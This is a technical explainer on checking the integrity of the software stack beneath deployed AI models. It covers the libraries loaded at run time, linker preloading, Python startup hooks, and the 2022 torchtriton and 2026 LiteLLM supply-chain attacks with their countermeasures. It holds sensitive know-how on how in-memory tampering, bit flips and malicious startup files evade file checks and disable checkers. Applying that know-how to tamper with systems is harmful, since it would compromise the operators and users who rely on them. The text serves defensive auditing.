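# Checking the integrity of numerical libraries and other software that AI models run on

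## What runs beneath a model and how it can be changed

A deployed neural network consists of weights, the numbers produced by training, and the software that applies them to each request. This software, called the inference stack, includes everything from Python packages through the machine-learning framework and numerical libraries down to the GPU driver and firmware. A model's developer usually writes very little of it. Li, Wang and colleagues point out in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* that the common frameworks depend on code from commercial vendors and thousands of outside contributors.

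Checking the integrity of the stack means finding out whether it is still the software that the operator chose and whether it computes correctly. Software can pass one of these checks and fail the other. For example, a library can be exactly the file that its publisher released and still return wrong results on a defective chip, while a hostile package can send the operator's passwords to a stranger without changing any results. The subject therefore includes more than tampering, which is a deliberate change to code or data by someone not authorised to make it.

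### One multiplication, from Python to the processor

Language models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices. At each layer, they multiply a matrix that represents the text by a matrix of weights. In PyTorch, a widely used framework, the programmer writes this operation as `torch.matmul(a, b)`. Red Hat's *Understanding ATen* (2026) traces this call down to the hardware when both matrices are in an NVIDIA GPU's memory.

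Python does none of the arithmetic. It passes the call to a binding, which is a piece of generated C++ code. The binding checks the types of the arguments and converts the Python objects into C++ ones, as Red Hat's *PyTorch Call Stack Deep Dive* (2026) shows for a similar function. A wrapper records the operation in case the program later needs gradients. The call then reaches the dispatcher, the part of PyTorch that selects an implementation.

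The dispatcher selects a function using keys attached to every tensor (PyTorch's term for an array of numbers), such as one for the CPU or one for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU computing. As Orenstein explains in *How Does the Dispatcher Work?* (2026), it adds the keys that the current context has switched on, removes those the context has excluded, and runs the function that a global table lists for the highest-ranking key that remains. Some of these functions leave the multiplication to others. Autocast, for example, converts the inputs of a matrix product to 16-bit numbers for speed and then sends the call back through the dispatcher. A setting elsewhere in the program can therefore change the arithmetic behind an unchanged line of Python. Extension packages can also add functions to the table. The table stays fixed once registration is over, so a later change to it would be suspicious,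 but a check that looks only at files would miss it.

For matrices on an NVIDIA GPU, the table leads to PyTorch code that calls cuBLAS. BLAS stands for Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms, the standard set of vector and matrix routines, which OpenBLAS and Intel MKL implement for CPUs. The most important routine here is GEMM, general matrix multiplication. Even on one machine, the code that runs can depend on the input. *Matrix multiplication source code?*, an older thread on PyTorch's forum, describes how PyTorch multiplied batches of matrices on a CPU with a simple built-in routine when the matrices were very small and with MKL, if available, when they were larger. An operator who tests a server with tiny matrices may never run the library that handles the real requests.

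OpenBLAS, MKL and cuBLAS usually reach the program as shared libraries, which are files of compiled code that the operating system loads on demand and several programs can use at once. The file's .text section holds the machine instructions, which occupy code pages in memory, the blocks from which the processor fetches instructions. Linux keeps one copy of the file's contents in memory, in the page cache, and all processes that use the file share it, so one altered page affects every model on the machine that depends on the library. Static linking instead copies the library's functions into each program, so there is no shared copy to corrupt, but each program has to be checked separately. Some compilers turn a whole model into one executable. Chen, Yuan and colleagues studied such executables in *BITSHIELD*, where the .text section holds the instructions for every layer and a data section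 holds the weights.

On a GPU there is one more step. cuBLAS contains many kernels, which are small programs that run on the GPU itself (unrelated to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system). The part of cuBLAS that runs on the CPU picks a kernel to suit the shapes of the matrices, the driver places the kernel's instructions in GPU memory, and many threads execute them in parallel. A check that reads only the host's memory (the memory attached to the CPU) does not cover the instructions in GPU memory. When the kernel finishes, PyTorch returns a new tensor to the Python program, with no indication of which code produced it.

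| Layer | Examples | Where its code is while the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | serving program, client libraries | host memory, loaded from Python files and shared libraries |
| Framework | PyTorch | host memory, mostly as shared libraries |
| Numerical library | OpenBLAS, Intel MKL, cuBLAS | host memory; cuBLAS also supplies code for the GPU |
| Compiled kernels | matrix multiplication, attention | GPU memory |
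| Operating system and driver | Linux kernel, GPU driver | protected part of host memory |
| Firmware | GPU and motherboard firmware | the devices themselves |

The weights are far larger than any of this code, and their size determines how much work many checks take. The running example here is a server for a model with 70 billion parameters, each a 16-bit weight. At two bytes each, the weights total 140 GB. Spread evenly over eight GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, they take up 17.5 GB on every GPU. The other 62.5 GB is for kernels, intermediate results and the key-value cache, which stores what the server has already computed about the text of each open request.

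### Four causes, and where each leaves a trace

Software may already be hostile when an operator installs it. In December 2022 someone uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. PyTorch's own index already used that name for a genuine component, but the installer gave PyPI precedence. People who installed the nightly test build of PyTorch on Linux between 25 and 30 December could receive the malicious package, which uploaded sensitive data from their machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious PyTorch Package Downloaded Thousands of Times* reported more than 2,300 downloads. Attackers can also take over a genuine project's release process, as Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reported of LiteLLM, a gateway to AI services.

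Evidence of a malicious package is in the installed files and the record of where they came from. With torchtriton, comparing the installed file with the one on PyTorch's own index would have revealed the difference. If the official channel itself distributes the malicious file, the two files match, so the operator has to check the package against its source code or build record instead. Tests of the arithmetic cannot detect a package that steals data but leaves the matrix products unchanged.

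Anyone who gains write access to the server's disk can also replace an intact numerical library after installation or edit a few of its bytes. In this case the change is in the file on disk, so the operator can detect it with a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the file. The operator records the hash at installation, computes it again later and compares the two. Nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. Modification dates are weaker evidence because anyone who can write to a file can usually reset its dates too.

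A checksum does a similar job with less computation but without that guarantee. A simple checksum might be the sum of all the bytes in a file. An accidental change to one byte would change the sum, but an attacker could raise one byte by five and lower another by five to keep it the same. Real checksums are better than this one, but they are also designed to catch accidents, so an attacker may be able to change a file without changing its checksum.

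A digital signature links a file to an identity. The publisher computes it from the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed this exact file, but not that the file is harmless or that the publisher controlled its own build system when the file was built.

Software can be changed in memory while it runs, without any change to its files on disk. *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), a report from the CERT Coordination Center, describes a flaw that let an ordinary user do this. The flaw, public since 29 April 2026 and present in Linux kernels from version 4.17 on, let the user change four bytes at a time in the page cache, the copy held in memory, of any file they could read. Linux did not mark the page as modified, so it never wrote the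 change to disk. Li and colleagues achieved a comparable effect on OpenBLAS by using a weakness in the memory chips to flip a single bit.

According to the CERT Coordination Center, a change of this kind gets past checksums and file-integrity tools. This is true of a check that ran before the change or one that reads the disk directly. An ordinary read of the file, however, comes from the page cache, so a hash computed that way while the altered page is still in memory should differ from the recorded one. The trace disappears when the system drops the page or restarts, and an investigator who later examines a copy of the disk finds a clean file. Changes to weights in GPU memory are just as short-lived, and an ordinary read of the weights file would not reveal them because the GPU's copy is not in the page cache.

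Finally, a computation can go wrong even if nobody has tampered with anything. A defective processor can return a wrong result for certain inputs without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. A faulty compiler can translate correct source code into wrong instructions. Hashes match in both cases, because the defective chip runs the right file and the miscompiled library is the one its publisher built and signed. Only the computed results show the fault. Running the same computation on another machine helps to tell the two faults apart. A healthy chip gives a different answer from the defective one, whereas a miscompiled library gives the same wrong answer on every chip of that type. In that case, only a different build or an independent implementation shows the error.

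### The reference value and the checker

Each of these checks compares a current reading (a hash of a file, a checksum of a memory region or the result of a test multiplication) with a reference value recorded when the operator had reason to trust the system. Without the reference value, the operator cannot tell from a library's hash whether the library has changed.

The reference used in an integrity check has to predate the change it is meant to detect. If an operator installs a malicious package and then records its hash, the package will match that hash for as long as it stays installed. The reference also has to be out of the attacker's reach. If the list of expected hashes is on the same disk as the libraries, with the same permissions, an attacker who replaces a library can also replace its hash in the list. The same rule applies to tests of arithmetic, even without an attacker. If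 a defective chip is used to compute the expected answer to a test, it will keep passing that test.

The program that makes the comparison needs the same protection. Existing defences for weights often compute a checksum before deployment and compare it with a fresh one at run time. Chen and colleagues showed why this can fail in a standalone executable, where the comparison routine is in the same .text section as the model's instructions. In their example, one flipped bit turned a harmless instruction into an early return, so a comparison later in the function never ran. The checksum method was sound and the stored value was correct, but the attack had changed the checker by the same means it would have used on the model.

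A checker in a separate program is unaffected by that change, but it still relies on the operating system to read memory, so an attacker who controls the operating system controls what the checker receives. Placing the checker on another machine, or in hardware that the server's software cannot write to, removes this dependence. Each step makes the checker harder for an attacker to reach, but usually also slower or less able to observe details. How isolated the checker needs to be depends on which cause of corruption the operator worries about. A checksum routine inside the model's own process is a reasonable guard against random memory errors but a poor one against an intruder with administrator rights.

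### Why correct libraries give different digits

Comparing results is harder than comparing files, because two correct libraries can disagree. Computers hold most fractional numbers in floating point, a format with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, and nearly every addition rounds its result to fit. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains the effect with decimal numbers of three digits. In that format, add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004:

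- From left to right, 1.00 + 0.004 = 1.004, which rounds to 1.00. Adding 0.004 again gives 1.00.
- With the small numbers first, 0.004 + 0.004 = 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 = 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

Every step is correct, but the totals differ in the last digit. The difference can be much larger when large terms cancel. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) gives the example of 10³⁰, −10³⁰ and 1. Adding them in that order gives 1, but adding −10³⁰ and 1 first gives a total of 0, because neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 10³⁰ are more than 10²² apart and the 1 is lost to rounding.

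Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of thousands of terms, which fast libraries split among many parallel units. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes two levels at which the order of addition is set. Tensor cores, the GPU circuits that multiply small blocks of a matrix, add in an order that software cannot change, but software determines how the blocks are combined. A new library version can change the order, and so can a different batch size (the number of requests the server processes together), because the library may then use a different kernel.

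This variation is less random than it looks. Thinking Machines Lab ran one matrix multiplication on a GPU a thousand times and got identical bits each time. But when it multiplied a single row alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows, the results for that row differed. True run-to-run variation arises in kernels that add partial results in whatever order the parallel units finish. Thinking Machines Lab says the normal forward pass of a language model doesn't need such kernels, but *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* examines an inference kernel that does work this way.

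Software that is working correctly can still produce noticeably different results from the same inputs. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a product that came out as 0.1630859375 when computed one way and 0.162109375 when computed another. These are neighbouring values in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, and differ by about 0.6%. In *Tile-Level Activation Overlap for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), between 4.5% and 11% of the output elements that PyTorch computed through cuBLAS differed from a 32-bit reference by more than 1%. The paper attributes this to the order and precision of the additions and does not treat the cuBLAS results as incorrect. An alarm set at 1% would have gone off thousands of times on a healthy library.

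Bit-for-bit comparison is therefore a fair test only when the hardware, library version, kernel settings and matrix shapes are all the same and the kernel adds in a fixed order. Under those conditions, even a single differing bit needs an explanation. Otherwise, the operator has to allow a tolerance, and a small deliberate change within that tolerance can go undetected.

One way to narrow the tolerance is to work out the order in which a library adds numbers and repeat it elsewhere. *A Second-Moment Theory for Floating-Point Reduction Trees* (2026) reconstructed the order of additions in a version of NumPy, a Python numerical library, and confirmed the reconstruction bit for bit. The other way is to make the order irrelevant. *CertiSum* (2026) describes exact accumulation, which keeps the running sum in a format wide enough to need no rounding until the end. Any two correct implementations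 then return the same bits if they add the same terms and round the final result the same way.

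## Listing the code that is actually loaded

An operator can check a library against a reference value only after finding out which file the model uses. A list of declared packages, such as the output of `pip list`, gives the name and version of every Python package on the server, but many of the files the processor runs have no entry of their own in that list.

### Libraries inside packages

Python packages with compiled code usually come as wheels, archives that the installer only has to unpack. A Linux system may lack the right numerical library, so the wheel usually includes a copy. The auditwheel tool adds this copy after the build and puts part of a hash in its file name so that it does not clash with another library of the same name.

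NumPy's standard Linux wheels contain OpenBLAS in this form, and SciPy's contain a second copy. PyTorch's standard wheels for x86 processors have MKL statically linked into one of PyTorch's own libraries. A process that imports all three packages therefore has three BLAS implementations in memory, and `pip list` may not mention any of them. Updating the Linux distribution's OpenBLAS changes none of the three.

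*PEP 770* (Larson, 2025), one of the design documents Python's developers use to agree on changes, calls such components phantom dependencies. Its example is the imaging package Pillow, whose wheel includes 16 shared libraries. The common scanners Syft and Grype detect none of them, because the package's metadata has no field for describing them.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) can fill this gap. It is a machine-readable list of software components, with versions, identifiers and often checksums. *PEP 770* reserves a directory for SBOMs inside each package, `.dist-info/sboms`, and requires installers to copy them from the wheel to the server. Larson used a modified auditwheel to write an SBOM for the libraries it bundled, and Syft and Grype could read it.

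Adoption began quickly but was far from complete in 2025. In *PEP 770 was accepted in April, what's happened since?*, Larson counted more than 300 projects that shipped SBOMs, and auditwheel had adopted the format. In August, the Python Software Foundation (2025) said NumPy was still evaluating it. A package without an SBOM may therefore still contain bundled libraries.

An SBOM is also only a claim by whoever built the package, so if the build tool records the wrong version, the scanner reports the wrong version too. Wheels for different platforms can contain different libraries, so Larson advises users to read the SBOM in the archive they installed. A *PEP 770* document covers only what is inside the package, so it omits the system's C library and the GPU driver.

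### How Linux chooses a library

The choice of file happens when the program runs. A compiled module usually asks for a library by name, without a directory, and a system program called the dynamic linker finds a matching file. If the process has already loaded a library of that name, the linker normally reuses it. Otherwise, according to the Linux man-pages' *ld.so(8)*, it searches in this order:

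1. directories in the requesting file's RPATH entry, if the file has no RUNPATH entry;
2. directories in the environment variable `LD_LIBRARY_PATH`;
3. directories in the requesting file's RUNPATH entry;
4. the system's cache of known libraries, `/etc/ld.so.cache`;
5. the default directories, such as `/lib` and `/usr/lib`.

RPATH and RUNPATH are search paths stored in the compiled file. They can be relative to that file's location, so a module in a wheel can find the library bundled beside it. An environment variable can redirect a search that relies on RUNPATH but not one that succeeds through RPATH. When the linker uses its cache, it gives priority to versions of a library in directories reserved for particular processor features, so two servers with identical packages can load different files if their processors differ.

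Before this search, the linker preloads any library named in the variable `LD_PRELOAD`, in its own `--preload` option or in the file `/etc/ld.so.preload`. Preloaded libraries load ahead of all others, and their functions can replace functions of the same name elsewhere. The file affects every dynamically linked program on the machine, whereas `LD_PRELOAD` affects the programs that inherit it. Many operators use preloading legitimately to install a faster memory allocator. A complete inventory records all three settings and `LD_AUDIT`, which loads libraries that observe the linker's work.

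Linux ignores or restricts these variables for programs that run with raised privileges, but not for an ordinary Python server. The variables appear in the process's starting environment, which Linux exposes in `/proc/<pid>/environ`, where `<pid>` is the process number. They don't change the library files, so every file on the server could match its recorded hash while the process runs a different library from the one the operator expects.

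### Reading the running process

Using the linker to list a Python program's dependencies before it runs gives a misleadingly short list, because the interpreter itself needs only a few libraries. Importing NumPy or PyTorch loads more, and some libraries load only when a request first needs them.

The better source is the process's memory map, which Linux provides as `/proc/<pid>/maps`. Each line gives a range of addresses, its permissions and the file behind it, if there is one. Selecting the ranges with execute permission lists every shared library whose instructions the process can run. The word "(deleted)" after a path means someone has removed or replaced the file since the process loaded it. This often follows a routine upgrade without a restart, but hashing the file now at that path would still check the wrong code.

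Reading the map barely slows inference. The operator should read it after the server has handled some realistic requests, so that libraries loaded on demand are present, and again later. The map identifies files but not the functions inside them, so it doesn't show that PyTorch's library contains MKL. It also omits instructions in GPU memory, and it omits ordinary Python modules because the interpreter reads them as data. Python lists imported modules separately in `sys.modules`, but any code in the process can edit that list.

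For BLAS, the threadpoolctl package gives more detail. Its documentation, joblib's *Thread-pool Controls*, includes a report for a process that uses OpenBLAS, with the file's path, version 0.3.17 and the architecture "Haswell". Haswell is the family of Intel processors for which OpenBLAS has selected its routines. One OpenBLAS file can hold routines for many processors, so two servers with the same file hash may still run different instructions and round differently.

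The same documentation shows that a loaded library may not be in use. FlexiBLAS is a wrapper that can switch between BLAS implementations while a program runs. In joblib's example, a process switches from OpenBLAS to MKL. Both remain in memory, but FlexiBLAS sends its calls only to MKL. An operator who saw OpenBLAS in the memory map and tested that file would be testing a library that FlexiBLAS no longer calls.

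Threadpoolctl can also miss libraries or report the wrong version. Its source code, joblib's *threadpoolctl.py*, checks whether each loaded library's file name starts with a known prefix, such as `libopenblas` or `libmkl_rt`. It therefore misses a BLAS that has been renamed or built into another library, as MKL is in PyTorch. The tool gets the version number by calling a function in the library itself, so a modified OpenBLAS could return any number. The report is useful for finding the right file to hash, but the file still needs to be hashed.

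The tool has to run inside the server process to report what the live server has loaded. Its command-line form starts a fresh Python process and imports the packages there, possibly with different environment variables from the server's.

### Code compiled on the spot

Some of the code in a running server was never in any package. For example, Python compiles each source file to bytecode, instructions for its interpreter, and saves the result in a `.pyc` file. By default, it reuses the `.pyc` file if the source file's size and modification time match the values stored in the `.pyc`. Hashing only the `.py` files would therefore miss a change to the bytecode that Python runs.

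GPU kernels go through a similar process. Triton is a compiler for kernels written in a form of Python, and PyTorch's `torch.compile` function translates parts of a model into new kernels, typically using Triton for GPUs and C++ for CPUs. Both tools compile a kernel when the server first needs it. This can take minutes for a large model, so they save the results on disk. Triton's default cache is `.triton/cache` in the user's home directory, while `torch.compile` uses a directory beginning with `torchinductor_` in the system's temporary directory. Environment variables can change both locations.

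Triton finds a cached kernel by a hash of the compilation inputs, including the source code, compiler version and options. The hash does not cover the compiled result, so if someone alters that result, its name in the cache stays the same and Triton can load it as usual. An operator can guard against this by filling the cache on a trusted machine, recording a hash of every file and giving the server read-only access. The operator can also delete the cache and compile again, but this lengthens the restart. The new files may also differ from the old ones without any tampering, because some settings make the compiler time several versions of a kernel and keep the fastest.

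The GPU driver can also compile code. NVIDIA's libraries usually contain native instructions for particular GPU models and may also contain PTX, intermediate code that isn't tied to one model. If the library has no suitable native version, the driver translates the PTX as it loads the kernel and normally caches the result, by default under `.nv/ComputeCache` in the user's home directory on Linux. A driver update can therefore change the instructions the GPU runs even if every Python package stays the same, so the inventory has to include the driver version.

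PyTorch's profiler can list the names of the kernels that run during a request. This helps find unexpected kernels, but the names don't show what the kernels contain. CPU code compiled at run time is harder to trace to the library that created it, because it may appear in the memory map as an executable range with no file behind it. A common source of such code is oneDNN, an Intel library inside PyTorch that generates machine code for the processor it is running on.

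### Code that runs when Python starts

A package can run code in a server that never imports it. At startup, before running the program's first line, Python loads a module called `site`, which looks for `.pth` configuration files in the directories that hold installed packages. According to the documentation for Python's *site*, these files add directories to the places where Python looks for modules, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with `import`, including any further statements on the same line. Python then tries to import two optional modules, `sitecustomize` and `usercustomize`, in which administrators and users can put any code.

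Warsaw (2026) notes in *PEP 829* that recent supply-chain attacks have used the executable lines in `.pth` files. The proposal moves startup code to new `.start` files, where each entry names a function inside a module. Listing these files shows where startup code comes from, and an auditor can read the named function instead of a string of statements. Python 3.15.0 includes the change, as van Kemenade (2026) announced in *Python 3.15.0 (final) is here!* on 9 October.

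The new `.start` files make startup code easier to find but don't make it safe. In the discussion of *PEP 829*, Python's Steering Council, the elected body that rules on such proposals, pointed out that a malicious installed package can still run code at startup. Python 3.15 also still executes `import` lines in a `.pth` file unless a `.start` file with the same name exists. According to Python's documentation, that support ends in version 3.18.

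An inventory must therefore include every `.pth` and `.start` file in the package directories, including the user's own directory, and any copy of the two customisation modules. A `.pth` or `.start` file's name may be unrelated to the package that installed it. An executable line is not alarming in itself, since setuptools, a standard packaging tool, installs one.

Startup hooks also run before the inventory script if it is written in Python and runs in the same environment, so they could change what it reports. Starting Python with the `-S` option skips the `site` module, and reading the files from a separate, trusted environment avoids the installed interpreter as well.

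### Reconciling one process

Suppose the server for the 70-billion-parameter model uses NumPy and PyTorch, both installed from standard wheels. The operator sends it some requests, lists the executable ranges in its memory map and looks for the package that each mapped file belongs to. Every installed wheel has a file called RECORD that lists its contents, and the Linux package manager can match system files to their packages. RECORD also contains hashes, but it is on the same disk as the libraries, so the operator uses it only to match files to packages.

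cuBLAS is easy to account for, because PyTorch's usual GPU wheels obtain it from a separate NVIDIA package that does appear in `pip list`. The operator might classify the remaining differences as follows:

| In the memory map | What accounts for it | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBLAS, under `numpy.libs` | NumPy's RECORD | bundled |
| `libtorch_cpu.so`, with MKL inside | PyTorch's RECORD and its printed build settings | bundled |
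| `libc.so.6` | the Linux distribution's C library package | system-supplied |
| `libcuda.so.1` | the NVIDIA driver installation | system-supplied |
| a small library in Triton's cache | a Triton kernel that the server uses | generated |
| an executable range with no file | possibly oneDNN | unexplained until confirmed |
| `/opt/tools/libfastalloc.so` | an entry in `/etc/ld.so.preload`, but no package | unexplained |

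The preload entry shows how the last library got into the process, but not who put it there or what it does. The library's name suggests that it is a memory allocator. To test that, the operator can start a copy of the server on an isolated machine with the linker's `LD_DEBUG` variable set to `bindings`, which logs the library that supplies each function. An allocator should supply functions such as `malloc` and `free`. If the library also supplies matrix multiplication, it is more than an allocator. Even if the log shows only the expected functions, the library could still be malicious, because it can run its own code as soon as it loads. The operator still needs to find the library's publisher and compare the file with the published one.

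Each declared package also has to be checked against the process. Some will have no file in the map. Many of these contain only Python code, so their modules may appear in `sys.modules`, and others are installed but unused. An unused package still belongs in the inventory if it has a startup hook. Removing it, if nothing needs it, leaves less code to check.

Servers of this size often run one process per GPU, which would give eight memory maps here. The maps should be nearly identical apart from the addresses, so a library that appears in only one of them needs an explanation even if it belongs to a declared package.

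## Checking a package before installing it

An inventory covers the packages already on a server, but each upgrade brings in files that the operator has never examined. The safest time to examine them is before installation, because afterwards the package's startup hooks can run whenever anyone starts Python, even to investigate the package. A package that comes as source code can run commands even earlier, while the installer builds it. To inspect a new release safely, an operator can download the wheel on a separate machine and open it as a zip archive without installing it.

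There are five checks: a pinned version, a pinned hash, a publisher's signature, a provenance attestation and a waiting period. They happen once per release, away from the server, so they don't slow inference. Two attacks on the same package in 2026 are a good test of all five.

### The attacks on LiteLLM

The LiteLLM gateway takes requests in one format and forwards them to models from many providers. It often holds the keys to its users' accounts with those providers, which makes it attractive to thieves.

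On 24 March, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they bypassed the project's release process. They used a stolen upload token, according to a PyPI advisory cited in Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026). The same attackers had already compromised Trivy, a security scanner used in LiteLLM's build system, and the token had leaked through it. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) notes that the project's GitHub repository had no matching release for either version.

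The attack was discovered because the attackers made a mistake. Version 1.82.8 of LiteLLM contained a startup file that launched a second Python process. As Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains, that process ran the same file and launched a third, and so on until the machine ran out of memory. The machine belonged to Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, who traced the crash to LiteLLM and warned others.

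Accounts of how long the packages were available range from 40 minutes to three hours. LiteLLM says they went up at 10:39 UTC and that PyPI quarantined them about 40 minutes later. Wiz gives almost the same end time, 11:25, but puts the start at about 8:30. LiteLLM's start time is more exact and comes from the project itself, so the best estimate is 40 to 46 minutes. LiteLLM still advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package with pip before 16:00 that day to check their systems. Searching build logs for the whole period from 8:00 to 16:00 takes an operator little extra work.

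LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process. *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* (Dholakia) lists separate repositories for testing and release, uploads to PyPI without long-lived passwords, and signatures on the project's Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. On 21 October, attackers used this improved process to publish a malicious version, 1.107.0. LiteLLM (2026) wrote that "our own release pipeline built, signed and published" the package.

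The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises LiteLLM's root-cause analysis. In May, someone committed the master key of an internal platform to a public repository. The team noticed and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. In October, the attackers used the key to access the platform, where they found a GitHub token with the organisation owner's permissions. They later obtained two engineers' tokens. That week, the project had relaxed its approval rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. Early reports said the tokens came from LiteLLM's logs, but the project has since said that some of its first status updates were wrong.

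The altered process took its code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm. The genuine repository is BerriAI/litellm, without the hyphen. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the official GitHub source for version 1.107.0 did not contain the malware.

Several security companies spotted the October release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), but it stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The malicious Docker images remained available until 14:20. Wiz put PyPI downloads at about 49,000. Many downloads come from automated systems and mirrors, so the number of victims may be much lower.

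### Pinned versions

If a requirements list contains only the name `litellm`, the installer normally picks the newest version it can use. Writing `litellm==1.82.6` instead pins the version, so the installer accepts only a release with that number. Anyone who had pinned an earlier version and kept it would have avoided both attacks on PyPI. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected by the March attack because it used a pinned version.

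The pins have to cover every package in the environment. LiteLLM warned that users could have installed its package in March without asking for it, because another package, such as an agent framework, depended on it without specifying a version.

The contents of a release can change while its version number stays the same. PyPI does not let a publisher replace a file under the same name, but one release can have many files for different platforms. Installers usually choose a wheel over source code, and a platform-specific wheel over a generic one. An attacker with a stolen upload token could therefore add a wheel to an old release and reach people who had pinned that version. In 2026, PyPI restricted adding files to old releases, which makes this attack harder, but recent releases are still open to it.

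Names outside PyPI can be less stable, because they can be reassigned to different code. On 21 October, LiteLLM's Docker tags `latest` and `main-stable` pointed to the malicious image, so a server that used either tag could have received the malware without any change to its configuration. In the attack on Trivy, the attackers moved existing version tags to malicious code, so projects that referred to those tags ran it under an old version number.

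### Pinned hashes

Pinning a hash as well as a version fixes the package's contents. The operator records a cryptographic hash of each approved file, usually SHA-256, in the list of requirements. When run with `--require-hashes`, pip computes the hash of each file it downloads and stops if the result isn't on the list. It also requires a hash for every dependency, so omitting one causes an error. A release can have several approved hashes because it can have several files. Tools such as pip-compile and uv can generate the list, including the hashes.

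This check would have stopped the malicious torchtriton package of 2022 for anyone who had recorded the genuine file's hash. A pinned hash also blocks a wheel that someone adds to an old release, even if PyPI accepts it. Docker's equivalent is the image digest, a hash that, unlike a tag, can't be moved to another image. Hashing the several gigabytes of PyTorch and NVIDIA packages on the example server normally takes seconds.

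Like any reference value, a pinned hash must be recorded before the tampering in order to detect it. If an operator's automated update tool had looked for new releases at 11:00 UTC on 24 March, it would have downloaded a malicious version of LiteLLM and recorded its hash. Every server would then have received the same malware. The tool is both convenient and dangerous because it approves new files without anyone examining them.

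PyPI publishes a hash for every file, and pip checks downloads against it by default. But PyPI computes the hash from whatever the publisher uploads, so the malicious files had correct hashes too. The check mainly detects files that were damaged or replaced between PyPI and the user.

### Publishers' signatures

A signature can help with a new release, for which the operator has no recorded hash. The operator needs only the publisher's public key, obtained earlier or through a separate channel. After March, LiteLLM began signing its Docker images with cosign, a tool from the open-source software-signing project Sigstore. It advised users to fetch its public key from a specific commit, a recorded state of the source code. Git identifies each commit by a hash, so an attacker can't replace the key in that commit without changing the hash.

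An attacker who steals only an upload token can't produce a valid signature if the signing key is stored elsewhere. If LiteLLM had signed its PyPI packages this way before March, users who required a valid signature would have rejected both malicious versions. But LiteLLM started signing later, and signed only its Docker images.

In October the attackers controlled the release process, which signed the malicious images like any others, so they didn't need to steal the signing key. A user who checked the signature as LiteLLM instructed would have found it valid. The project replaced the key on 23 October and, according to LiteLLM (2026), switched in November to keyless signing, which uses a temporary key for each release. This leaves no permanent key for a thief to take and use to sign files elsewhere, but an attacker who can run the release process can still obtain a valid signature.

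### Provenance attestations

A provenance attestation adds information about how someone produced the file. PyPI's version follows *PEP 740* and usually relies on Sigstore. For a project that builds its releases on GitHub, the process works like this:

1. The workflow, an automated job that builds and publishes the package, gets a short-lived identity token from GitHub. The token names the repository and the workflow.
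2. The workflow creates a temporary pair of keys and sends Sigstore the public key with the token. Sigstore returns a certificate that links the key to that repository and workflow for a few minutes.
3. The workflow signs a statement that contains the package's file name and SHA-256 hash.
4. Sigstore adds an entry to a public log designed so that nobody can remove or alter entries unnoticed. The workflow discards the private key.

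PyPI checks the attestation when it receives the file. The project must have registered the repository and workflow through Trusted Publishing, which gives registered workflows temporary upload tokens. Anyone can later download the attestation and verify it again. `pip install` doesn't verify attestations, so the operator needs a separate tool, such as pypi-attestations.

A valid signature is only the beginning of that verification. Anyone with a GitHub account can obtain a genuine Sigstore certificate for their own repository. The operator has to decide in advance which identity is acceptable and compare each part of the attestation with it:

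| Part of the attestation | Compare it with | Possible meaning of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| file hash | hash of the downloaded file | the attestation belongs to another file |
| repository that ran the workflow | repository behind earlier releases | someone else built the file, or the project has moved |
| workflow | the project's usual release workflow | another job in the repository built the file |
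| commit | commit that the project tagged for this release | the build used unreviewed code or instructions |
| source repository, if separate | the project's official repository | the code came from somewhere else |

A program should make these comparisons and require an exact match, because a person can easily miss one hyphen. Sigstore certificates from GitHub also contain numeric identifiers for the repository and its owner. These are safer than names, because another account may be able to take over a name after its owner gives it up.

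Help Net Security reports that in October the build records for the Docker image listed the wrong source repository, Berri-AI/litellm instead of BerriAI/litellm. A user who compared the two names would have rejected the image, even though its signature was valid.

The same test could have had a different result for the PyPI package. The certificate in a PyPI attestation identifies the repository where the workflow ran, but a workflow can download its source code from anywhere. LiteLLM published from a private release repository, and Trusted Publishing accepts uploads only from a registered repository and workflow. So if the malicious package had an attestation, its certificate would probably have named the genuine release repository. The commit might have exposed the attack, because the attackers had changed the workflow's instructions. But outsiders can't inspect a private repository, so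 they would have struggled to tell an attacker's commit from a legitimate one.

Comparing the package's contents with the public source would have revealed a problem in both cases. In March there was no matching release to compare with, which was reason enough not to install the package. In October the source was public and clean, but the package had three additional files, `cook.pth`, `cook.py` and `sitecustomize.py`, which an operator could have found by comparing the wheel's file list with the tagged source. OSV's *MAL 2026 2144* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, identifies one of these files as a credential stealer and another as a program that fetched more code every hour.

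LiteLLM made this comparison after the March attack. For its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6, it computed the hash of each published file, searched the file for known signs of the malware and compared the contents with the corresponding Git commit. The method works well for Python code, which wheels contain in readable form. Compiled libraries can't be compared directly with their source code, so checking them requires rebuilding them from that source.

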